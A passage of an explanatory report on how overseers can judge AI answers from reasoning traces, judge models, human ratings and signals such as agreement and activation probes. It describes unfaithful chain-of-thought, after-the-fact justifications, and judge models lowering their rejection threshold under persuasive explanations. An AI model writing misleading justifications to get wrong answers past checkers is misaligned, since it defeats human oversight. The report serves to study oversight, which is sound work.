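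The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the last three sets, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

Across the eight sets, accuracy with a trace tends to be lower where the truncation score shows more dependence on the trace (correlation −0.88). This is probably because the sets differ in difficulty, since a model can answer an easy science question without its trace. The correlation uses averages for whole sets of questions, so it doesn't show whether the answers that depend on the trace are less accurate within a set.

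Lanham and colleagues also planted mistakes in the model's stated reasoning, and in one example the mistake clearly affected the answer. The question was what share of a population has at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and settled on 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

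Two further tests checked for less obvious ways that a trace could be misleading. Replacing the trace with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over having no trace, so the model wasn't just benefiting from extra time to compute. Rewording the trace barely reduced accuracy, so the useful information probably wasn't hidden in the choice of words.

Tests that change the trace and tests that look for omissions don't always identify the same questions as unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithfulness was more common on questions where the model's initial belief was weak, but that the model mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace when that belief was strong. A trace can be unnecessary for reaching an answer and still accurately describe why the model believes it.

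### Faithfulness and accuracy measured together

Few of these studies compare faithfulness with accuracy. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, did so for 12 open-weight reasoning models on seven kinds of task. They inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's trace, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. To count as faithful, a model had to meet two conditions:

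- Every part of its output supported the same answer as the part before, or openly explained the change. This had to hold with and without the inserted argument.
- The inserted argument changed the conclusion of the trace or the final answer.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases, usually because they changed sides without explanation after the inserted argument. Once Han and colleagues controlled for differences between models and between tasks, the correlation between faithfulness and accuracy was 0.09, which isn't distinguishable from zero. They compared averages for each model on each task, so faithfulness and accuracy could still be linked in individual answers.

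Their definition also makes faithfulness less likely to correlate with accuracy. A model that silently corrects the inserted mistake counts as unfaithful even though its answer is right. A model that openly points out the mistake and keeps its original answer also counts as unfaithful, because the second condition requires a change. An overseer would welcome either response, especially the open correction.

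*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* measured both properties on the same responses. A language model identified which earlier steps each step logically needed. The researchers then measured how much the answering model's predictions depended on those steps and how much on the rest of the trace. Dependence on the rest counts as unfaithful, because the written argument gives no reason for it.

For the largest model, the paper's figures convert to these AUROCs for predicting that an answer is wrong.

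| | MATH | Omni-MATH-2 | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness of the whole trace | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Unfaithfulness of the final answer step | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| How much the answer depended on its supporting steps | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The first two rows are close to 0.5, and the two mathematics benchmarks show the opposite direction from the third benchmark, whose questions combine several facts. A score that penalized unfaithfulness would have helped on some questions and hurt on others.

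The third row, which measures *faithful* dependence, is more surprising because higher values were associated with wrong answers on all three benchmarks. Difficulty is again a likely explanation, since the model may rely more on its written steps for questions it can't answer directly. The comparison didn't control for difficulty, and the association was weaker in the other models.

In every model and benchmark, the model was less sure of answers that depended more on unrelated steps. The correlation between this unfaithfulness and the model's uncertainty ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. These answers weren't consistently less accurate, so the link is of little use to an overseer.

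### When the model has to write it out

The objection is weaker if the model can't do the task without writing out the steps, because the text is then part of how it gets the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Sydney Von Arx (2025) for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

The best evidence is in Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). For questions that a model had answered correctly, they changed one step of its reasoning trace, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue from there. This table gives the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

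| | Right normally | Wrong after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (hard reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the task was for the model, the more often a planted error led to a wrong answer. Some of the increase is an artifact of scoring. Human annotators who checked a random sample put the three rates at 0%, 15% and 24%, which are in the same order but closer together.

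A model that is unsure of its answer might also accept any confident claim, whether or not it was using the trace, and many of the planted errors just asserted a wrong answer. But on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, changing a number in the trace led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for errors stated in words, so the model was evidently calculating with the numbers in the trace. On school mathematics, where Gemma could usually get the answer anyway, changing a number had an effect only 3.9% of the time.

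The pattern doesn't always hold. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar one, but a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output went wrong after only 2.7% to 16.8% of planted errors, and its error rates didn't follow task difficulty. Jia and Mu suggest that it had learned to check its work during training. Han and colleagues also found the lowest rates of faithfulness in code and mathematics (24% and 28%, against 70% for legal questions), where written steps might seem most necessary. However, their test counts it as a failure when a model corrects a mistake without saying so, and mistakes in mathematics and code may be easier for a model to notice and correct.

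Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model needed its reasoning traces. They trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, once with written reasoning and once without. On some puzzles, cutting the trace barely changed the answer, and a second model could get little from the text. The version trained to answer directly did about as well or better on these puzzles, so the traces were probably unnecessary.

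They also separate two problems that an overseer could easily confuse. A trace may be easy to check but have no effect on the answer, or it may affect the answer but be too vague for a validity checker to assess, however faithful it is.

A difficult question doesn't always require written steps. It may depend on an obscure fact, and if a model doesn't know the fact, a hint will help but writing more won't. This may explain why Anthropic found that models were less likely to mention using a hint on harder questions, which seems to contradict Jia and Mu. Anthropic's researchers say their tasks weren't difficult enough to require written reasoning, and that a model might have to reveal its real reasoning on tasks that were.

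Dependence on a trace also doesn't mean that the trace improves the answer. In Lanham and colleagues' results, LogiQA had the second-highest truncation score, yet the trace raised accuracy by only about one point. Across all eight sets of questions, the truncation score correlates at 0.72 with the gain in accuracy, but the correlation falls to −0.10 when AQuA is excluded.

The finding about necessary traces therefore limits the objection more than it supports the reply. It shows that some traces aren't after-the-fact explanations, so an error in one of them is a good reason to doubt the answer. But it doesn't show that well-reasoned traces come with right answers. Researchers could test this by scoring the validity of many traces, cutting each trace to see whether the answer depends on it, and checking whether validity predicts correctness better for the traces that the answer depends on.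 None of these studies did so.

An overseer can at least estimate whether a trace was necessary by giving the model similar questions with known answers, once with reasoning and once without. If accuracy is the same, the model probably doesn't need its traces for that kind of question, so a mistake in a trace is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong.

### Why an unfaithful signal may not last

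The model in the invented example made up all its reasons after answering, but when a checker found no fault in its justification, the answer still had an 84% chance of being right. That depended on the model being bad at defending wrong answers, since only 40% of its justifications for them passed the checker. Suppose a newer version is no more accurate but writes better, so that 85% of its justifications for wrong answers pass. An answer whose justification passes then has a 71% chance of being right, barely above the 70% for all its answers.

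Such a change is harder when the answer depends on the written steps. If a model gets a perimeter wrong because it added the legs of the triangle, it can't remove that mistake from its working and still reach the same answer by the same route. It would have to calculate correctly or stop relying on what it writes. Because it could stop relying on the written steps, a faithful trace doesn't guarantee that a reasoning score will keep predicting correctness. A score can also predict correctness when the text isn't faithful, but the overseer then has one less reason to expect that to continue.

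## Who should read the reasoning: people or judge models

An overseer can read a model's stated reasoning or give it to a judge model. People usually read written advice themselves and form an impression of how good it is. The organizers of the ACE forecasting tournament collected thousands of such impressions during its final season, and the data show how useful they are.

### Forecasters rating forecasters

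The organizers showed some of the rationales as tips to other forecasters, who rated each one's usefulness from 1 to 5 using a checklist of good forecasting habits from the tournament's training course. These raters knew the subject because they had already forecast the same questions themselves. Karvetski and colleagues compared the average ratings with their reasoning score, which used weights fitted only to earlier seasons. They later repeated the comparison in the experiment with new forecasters and questions that resolved in 2025. The table gives correlations with accuracy.

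| | Readers' average rating | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, single forecasts | .07 | .23 |
| ACE, forecasters | .40 | .50 |
| 2025 experiment, single forecasts | .19 | .16 |
| 2025 experiment, forecasters | .33 | .46 |

The readers did very badly in the first row, which covers 5,190 rationales, but the comparison is unfair to them. They saw only the rationale, so they couldn't assess whether the reasons fit the forecaster's probability, which has the largest weight in the score.

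The readers also disagreed with each other a lot. The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Among pairs of readers who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average kappa was .24. When the researchers reduced the scale to "above 3" and "3 or below", pairs agreed 68.6% of the time, but kappa fell to .12. That implies pairs would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance, because most of the ratings were in the same category.

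Disagreement among readers can't explain why the correlation with accuracy was only .07, though, because averaging the ratings removes most of its effect. Each rationale had about 11 ratings, and two readers' ratings had an average correlation of .33. By a standard formula, two averages of 11 ratings each would correlate at (11 × .33) / (1 + 10 × .33), or about .84. The readers as a group therefore had a fairly stable opinion, but it had little to do with accuracy. An overseer is usually a single reader, and by the same reasoning, a single reader's ratings would have correlated with accuracy at only about .04.

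In the 2025 experiment, readers did slightly better than the score on single forecasts. They rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts, which may be a better question than how well it follows a checklist. The score was also at a disadvantage because its weights came from a different tournament. The ratings and the score correlated at only .26, so the best weighted combination of the two would have reached about .22. In ACE, adding the ratings to the score would have gained almost nothing.

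### What the readers rewarded

The readers tended to rate longer rationales higher. In ACE, the square root of the word count correlated at .62 with the ratings and −.03 with forecast accuracy. Length was also the strongest single predictor of the ratings in the 2025 experiment, at .53.

Taken one at a time, most of the patterns that readers liked were associated with greater accuracy. Readers preferred rationales that relied on facts and considered the time left, and they disliked hunches and one-sided evidence. Karvetski and colleagues also fitted two regressions on the 50 reasoning patterns and length, one to predict the ratings and the other to predict accuracy. The weights from the two regressions had a correlation of just .06.

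Length had the largest weight in predicting the ratings and a slightly negative weight in predicting accuracy. Extreme Confidence, or stating flatly that an event will or won't happen, had the largest weight in predicting accuracy, a negative one, and almost none in predicting the ratings. So these readers would probably like a long rationale full of facts that declares the outcome certain, when they should be suspicious of it.

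### People reading models' answers

The same weakness appears when people read text from language models. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for people who read the explanations, so the explanations failed to convey much of the information in that confidence.

In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in stated confidence and length. Each one opened by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and was either long (typically 64 to 115 words), short (24 to 34 words) or just that opening statement. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the opening statement alone, a difference that could easily be due to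 chance.

Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the expressions of certainty without regard to the model's actual confidence. In the cases where the two happened to match, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People can use a signal of correctness when the text contains one, but extra length doesn't provide it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations and links to sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, and each answer came with an explanation, links, both or neither. The last column shows the average of the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected.

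| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both kinds of answer. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. When they opened one for a wrong answer, they got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, but the links also gave them something to check that the model hadn't written.

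Visible contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, which is discouraging, but they accepted 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

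### Traces, summaries and arguments

Commercial models often show a summary of their reasoning, while some open models show the full trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared how these formats affect people judging answers to problems they couldn't easily solve themselves. High school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly answered eight problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were right. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment, and each of the five versions of the experiment had 25 participants.

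| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column false trust. It was highest when people saw only the answer, which contradicts their claim that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. People who saw the full trace judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, exactly the same as those who saw arguments for and against, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. Yet Palod and colleagues describe arguments for and against as the only format that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

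Of the four kinds of text, the argument for the answer led readers to accept wrong answers most often, as one would expect from text written to defend an answer whether or not it is right. People still said it helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, even though a different model had written the argument. They said this 83% of the time, more often than for any other format, compared with 57% for the trace.

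Whether people found a reasoning trace helpful was only weakly related to whether the answer was right. The study's figures imply that about 55% of the answers were right when people found the trace helpful and 44% when they didn't. Yet people accepted 87% of the answers in the first group and 36% in the second.

Models are also very good at persuading people in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found in four experiments with 6,923 people that AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers, largely because the AI systems could supply more information faster.

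### How consistent judge models are

Judge models at least agree with each other more than the tournament's readers did. When Karvetski and colleagues counted each pattern as present or absent, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 82% of the time, with a kappa of .56. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because it should be easier to agree on whether a rationale mentions the time left than on how useful it is overall.

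The judges' marks were also fairly stable under small changes to the prompt. Across six variations, 82% to 95% of GPT-4o's marks and 86% to 93% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed the same. Marking one pattern at a time changed far more marks, and removing the pattern names from the output also noticeably changed GPT-4o's. The weights in a reasoning score are specific to the prompt as well as the judge, so anyone who rewrites the prompt should test the score again.

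Consistent judges can share a bias. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which judge models favored longer answers and their own answers, and were influenced by the order of the answers.

Some of judge models' apparent favoritism toward their own answers may be ordinary leniency. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge their own answers to factual questions immediately after writing them. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers, but only 36.6% were right. When it judged the same kind of answers as an outsider, with the reasoning visible, it accepted 61.7%. Knowing that an answer was its own made almost no difference, but this test didn't ask the model to choose between its own work and someone else's.

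### A lower bar for every answer

Explanations could affect a judge in two quite different ways. They could help it tell right answers from wrong ones, or they could just make it more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two:

> discrimination: d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)
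>
> threshold: c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts more of both.

Cai and colleagues tested 14 judge models that can read images. The judges saw a medical image, chart or photograph, a question about it, and an answer that was right in 84 cases and wrong in 96. Without an explanation, they rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the right ones. With a plain explanation supporting the answer, these figures fell to 29.7% and 12.6%.

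Putting the averages into the formulas gives a d′ (discrimination) of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, while c (the threshold) falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues did the calculation separately for each judge and also found that the threshold clearly dropped, while any change in discrimination was too small to distinguish from zero.

Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges' gains on right answers offset most of their extra mistakes on wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss this change, which matters a great deal to an overseer whose main worry is accepting a wrong answer.

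Deliberate persuasion worked no better than plain explanation. Model-written arguments using 41 techniques, including threats and appeals to authority, reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points on average, compared with 12.7 for plain explanations. Generic filler text had almost no effect, and a trace copied from a different question made judges much more likely to reject the answer. The judges evidently responded to whether the text supported the answer.

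Two of the six commercial judges were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more wrong answers when given a plain explanation (68% instead of 61%). GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but on a separate set of questions it was swayed like the others.

### Stricter is not the same as better

In text-only tests, Tu and colleagues found that reasoning misled weak judges but sometimes helped strong ones. They gave Qwen3-8B 500 factual questions, and it answered 23.2% correctly. Judges assessed its answers first without the reasoning and then with it. The table below converts their figures into shares of the right and wrong answers.

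| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 58% → 33% | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 74% → 74% | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 63% → 76% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 76% → 84% | 1.9 → 1.6 |

Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every answer once it saw the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude made more correct judgments, and Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence. But about 77% of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its accuracy just by rejecting more of them. No judge in the table improved on d′, which measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The declines in d′ for the three strong judges are small enough that they could be due to chance, so the safest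 reading is that the reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude stricter.

That strictness may depend on how well the trace is written. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning for wrong answers was more plausible.

They also tested what the judges were reacting to by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into each trace, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. With all four at the beginning of the trace, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%. When all four statements were false, GPT-4o's rate was 23%, no lower than with true ones. The break in the flow of the text seems to have affected GPT-4o's judgments more than whether the text was true.

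### Solving the problem and judging the answer

Judge models can accept wrong answers even to questions they can answer themselves. Cai and colleagues tested this with 70 easy questions and deliberately wrong answers. The judges got 93% of the questions right when asked directly, but rejected only 84% of the wrong answers, and only 77% when a persuasive argument came with them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by 6 percentage points when it saw the arguments. Apparently, a judge that can solve a problem doesn't always do so when assessing someone else's solution.

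*C2-Faith* (2026) examined how OpenAI's o4-mini judged reasoning steps that researchers had altered. The model usually explained the alterations it caught by writing that the step didn't follow or contradicted something earlier, but when it missed one, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" or was a valid next step. It missed more alterations in steps that used procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", and caught more in steps with fractions and square roots, where there was something definite to check. Its explanations may not reflect how it reached its judgments, but the pattern suggests that it often accepted a step because it sounded right.

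### Setting up the reading

The tournament evidence suggests asking for separate marks on specific features instead of one overall impression, then using outcomes to decide how much each feature counts. A model given the 50 patterns and length predicted the readers' ratings with a correlation of .74. The readers' impressions therefore came largely from features that a judge model can also mark, and their main mistake was how they weighted them. People are unlikely to find the right weights by intuition, since most never see how a large set of rationales turned out.

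The tournament doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using a judge model, because nobody had people mark the 50 patterns separately and then fitted weights to their marks. The judge model's clearest advantage may be its low cost. Fitting the weights requires questions with known answers, and weights fitted to human forecasts may not suit reasoning written by a model.

It helps if the judge doesn't know which answer is supposed to be right. In the physics study by Yeadon's group, even the best checker passed most of the traces with wrong answers once it was told that those answers were correct. Hiding the model's own answer too would stop the judge from working backwards from it, but the judge then couldn't mark whether the reasons fit the answer, which was the most heavily weighted pattern for human forecasts. A reasonable compromise would be to show the judge the model's answer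 only after it has marked everything else, though none of these studies tried this.

A related option is to have the judge answer the question before it assesses the other model's answer. In a test of 10 judges by Cai and colleagues, this increased the rejection of wrong answers by 13% relative to judging with persuasive arguments alone. Telling judges to decide conservatively increased it by 25%. With either instruction, judges also accepted more right answers than they did without any explanation. Because that gain is measured against a different baseline, the two gains don't prove that judges got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The effects also varied widely between judges. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 23 points but slightly lowered InternVL3.5-8B's, so an overseer would have to test it on the judge they plan to use.

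Showing human readers arguments for and against an answer is promising but barely tested. In the study by Palod and colleagues, it reduced how often people accepted wrong answers from 54% to 47%. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

The quality of the opposing argument probably matters too. In the study's example, DeepSeek-R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but that DeepSeek-R1 hadn't made. A reader who can't do the mathematics can't tell such a list from a real objection. An argument that had to point to a particular line of the model's working would be easier to check, like the population figures that led some participants in Kim and colleagues' study to reject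 the answer about Brazil.

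## Turning the score into a weight alongside other signals

An overseer usually has other evidence from the model besides a reasoning score, some of which predicts correctness better than the stated reasoning does. The score is worth using only if it improves on predictions made from the other evidence.

### Four rival signals

| Signal | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and find the share of answers that match the most common one | Several runs |
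| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | One extra instruction |
| Token probabilities | Measure how strongly the model favored particular words or word pieces as it wrote | Access to the probabilities, which some companies limit or withhold |
| Activation probe | Train a small classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal activity | The model's weights, and many answers already marked right or wrong |

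Suppose a model answers the question about the triangle's perimeter eight times, and six of its answers are 30 cm. Agreement is 6/8, or 0.75. If the model's stated confidence in those six answers averages 0.90, the simplest way to combine the two signals is to average them, which gives 0.825.

A trace contains thousands of token probabilities, so researchers have to summarize them. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured a model's uncertainty at each token, then recorded its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, how steeply it fell, and how closely the fall followed a straight line. They fitted weights for these features separately for each of five small models. The weighted features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 on school mathematics, but 0.52 to 0.80 on logic puzzles, where they were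 almost useless for some models. The researchers compared their method with another measure based on token probabilities but not with any score based on the text, so a count of hedges might have predicted correctness just as well.

Internal activity can also differ in ways that a person can name. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write pairs of stories, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. They subtracted the average internal activity for one set of stories from the average for the other to get a direction that represented the concept. They tracked two such directions for uncertainty while Qwen3-8B reasoned about science and mathematics questions. Traces with right and wrong answers started at similar levels, but only those with right answers shifted sharply towards confidence near the end.

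That is a difference between averages, and Scherbakov and colleagues don't report how often the directions would rank a right trace above a wrong one. They also didn't compare traces on the same question, so the late shift may partly indicate that a question was easy.

### Comparisons on the same answers

AUROCs from different studies are hard to compare because the questions and models differ, so the best evidence comes from studies that computed several signals for the same answers.

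Stated confidence can be almost useless for telling a small model's right answers from its wrong ones. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for token probabilities and 0.805 for an activation probe. The model gave roughly maximum confidence to nearly 98% of its answers, and only 57% of those were right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe was also substantially better calibrated than stated confidence for two reasoning models on four sets of factual questions.

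Larger reasoning models state their confidence more usefully. These are average AUROCs for three of them on 17 tasks, from *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*:

| | Mathematics | Sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
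| Average of both, 2 runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both, 8 runs | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With two runs, the average of agreement and stated confidence beat either signal alone with eight. One reason is that agreement between two runs can only be 50% or 100%, so stated confidence helps by breaking ties. But the average was still clearly better at eight runs, where agreement can take many more values.

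For AI agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task, it helps to compare the actions as well as the results across repeated runs. *GraphACM* (2026) scored how consistent the actions were and reached an average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.769 for stated confidence. The study counted a task as a success if the agent completed it in at least half of ten runs, so the score predicts which tasks an agent can do rather than which runs succeeded.

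*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest comparison between text and internal activity. The researchers had two Qwen3 models solve hard mathematics problems. A classifier that used 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77. A probe of the models' hidden states reached 0.81 for both. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe would have to beat the classifier's AUROC by 0.05 to count as using information from the model's internal activity, and it didn't. Combining the probe with the text features did better than the text features alone, so the two signals only partly overlap.

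This is encouraging for overseers who can't see inside a model. But the comparison pooled different problems, and both methods may have done well largely by detecting which problems were hard.

### Hedges and length

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, computed 12 signals for nearly 75,000 answers. Eight models or model versions each answered every question eight times. Agreement was the strongest single signal. For the Qwen3 models, its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.81 to 0.89 on the other four benchmarks combined.

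On the same mathematics problems, the number of hedges in Qwen3-8B's output had an AUROC of 0.807. That is far better than the 0.57 for hedges in short factual answers, but it was mostly due to length. When Althoubi statistically removed the part of the hedge count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length gave 0.611, which fits the earlier finding by Wang's group that wrong responses contain somewhat more hedges per word.

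Token probabilities have a similar problem. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that discards traces with low token confidence and found that much of what the method detects is length. An overseer who combines hedges, token confidence and length may be measuring almost the same thing three times.

Lucky guesses also limit how well any signal can do on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions right. If each answer was either reliably right or a random guess, only 18.1% were reliably right, and 53% of the right answers were lucky guesses. Nothing in the model's output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even a perfect signal would have an AUROC of 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.735. Agreement's AUROC of 0.605 looks less bad against that limit than against 1.

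### What text adds once agreement is known

The fairest test of a reasoning score is to fit a model that predicts correctness from agreement and length, add the score, and see whether the predictions improve on new questions. The few studies that have done this found little or no improvement.

Althoubi combined six signals, including agreement, length, hedges and an activation probe, using weights fitted on one set of mathematics problems. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the combination's AUROC was 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, the difference was −0.0003, so the apparent improvement came from fitting the weights to a particular set of questions.

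Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, ran a similar test with token probabilities on 198 science questions. They used PR-AUC, which measures how well a signal picks out wrong answers. A useless signal scores about the same as the error rate. Agreement over 15 runs scored about 0.78, and token probabilities from one run scored about 0.42. Combining them raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045 across the three models. Each gain could be due to chance, though all three models improved.

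Both studies used only crude features of the text, such as its length and number of hedges. A check for false steps uses different information and could add more, but neither study measured how much such a check adds to agreement.

It may also help to check whether a trace reaches the same answer when part of it is regenerated. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut traces off partway through and had the model write the rest again. Traces with right answers reached the same answer again more often than traces with wrong ones. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) notes that this held in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.80 for separating right from wrong answers to the same question. The method requires extra runs, but nobody has to judge the reasoning.

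### From a hedge to a probability

AUROC doesn't tell an overseer how far to change their estimate for a particular answer. A likelihood ratio does. It is the share of wrong answers that have some feature divided by the share of right answers that have it, and it follows from Bayes' rule that

> odds of error after seeing the feature = odds of error before × likelihood ratio

The odds of error are the probability that an answer is wrong divided by the probability that it is right. In the short factual answers that Sadi's group studied, hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. A hedge therefore multiplies the odds of error by a likelihood ratio of 0.247 / 0.111, or about 2.2. The absence of a hedge multiplies them by 0.753 / 0.889, or about 0.85.

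About 44% of those answers were wrong, which makes the odds of error roughly 0.80. A hedge raises the odds to 1.78, a 64% chance of error. The absence of a hedge lowers them to 0.67, a 40% chance. For a model that is wrong only 5% of the time, the same ratios give quite different results:

| Error rate before | With a hedge | Without a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 64% | 40% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 4.3% |

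When the more accurate model hedges, its chance of error doubles, but its answer is still about 90% likely to be right. A feature would need a likelihood ratio of 19 to raise the estimated chance of error from 5% to 50%.

The second row is also correct only if a more accurate model would hedge in the same proportions, which may not be true. Even in the data from Sadi and colleagues, the ratio for a hedge was 2.7 (22.3% / 8.2%) for complete questions but only 1.7 (27.3% / 16.4%) for questions with missing information. An overseer should measure the ratio on questions like their own.

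### Signals that overlap

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several signals is correct only if the signals are independent among right answers and also among wrong ones, and most of the signals here aren't.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. It writes a long trace for 40% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Long traces contain a hedge 75% of the time and short ones 10% of the time, whether or not the answer is right.

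A long trace has a likelihood ratio of 2. Hedges appear in 36% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones, so a hedge on its own has a ratio of about 1.6. Multiplying the two gives 3.1, which implies that an answer with a long, hedged trace has a 44% chance of being wrong. But only 60 of the 180 such answers (33%) are wrong, the same rate as for all long traces, because a hedge adds no information once the overseer knows the length.

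A logistic model handles this by fitting all the weights together. It predicts

> log(odds of error) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a signal, each b is a weight, and log is the natural logarithm. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. In the invented example, it would give length a weight of 0.98 and hedges a weight of zero.

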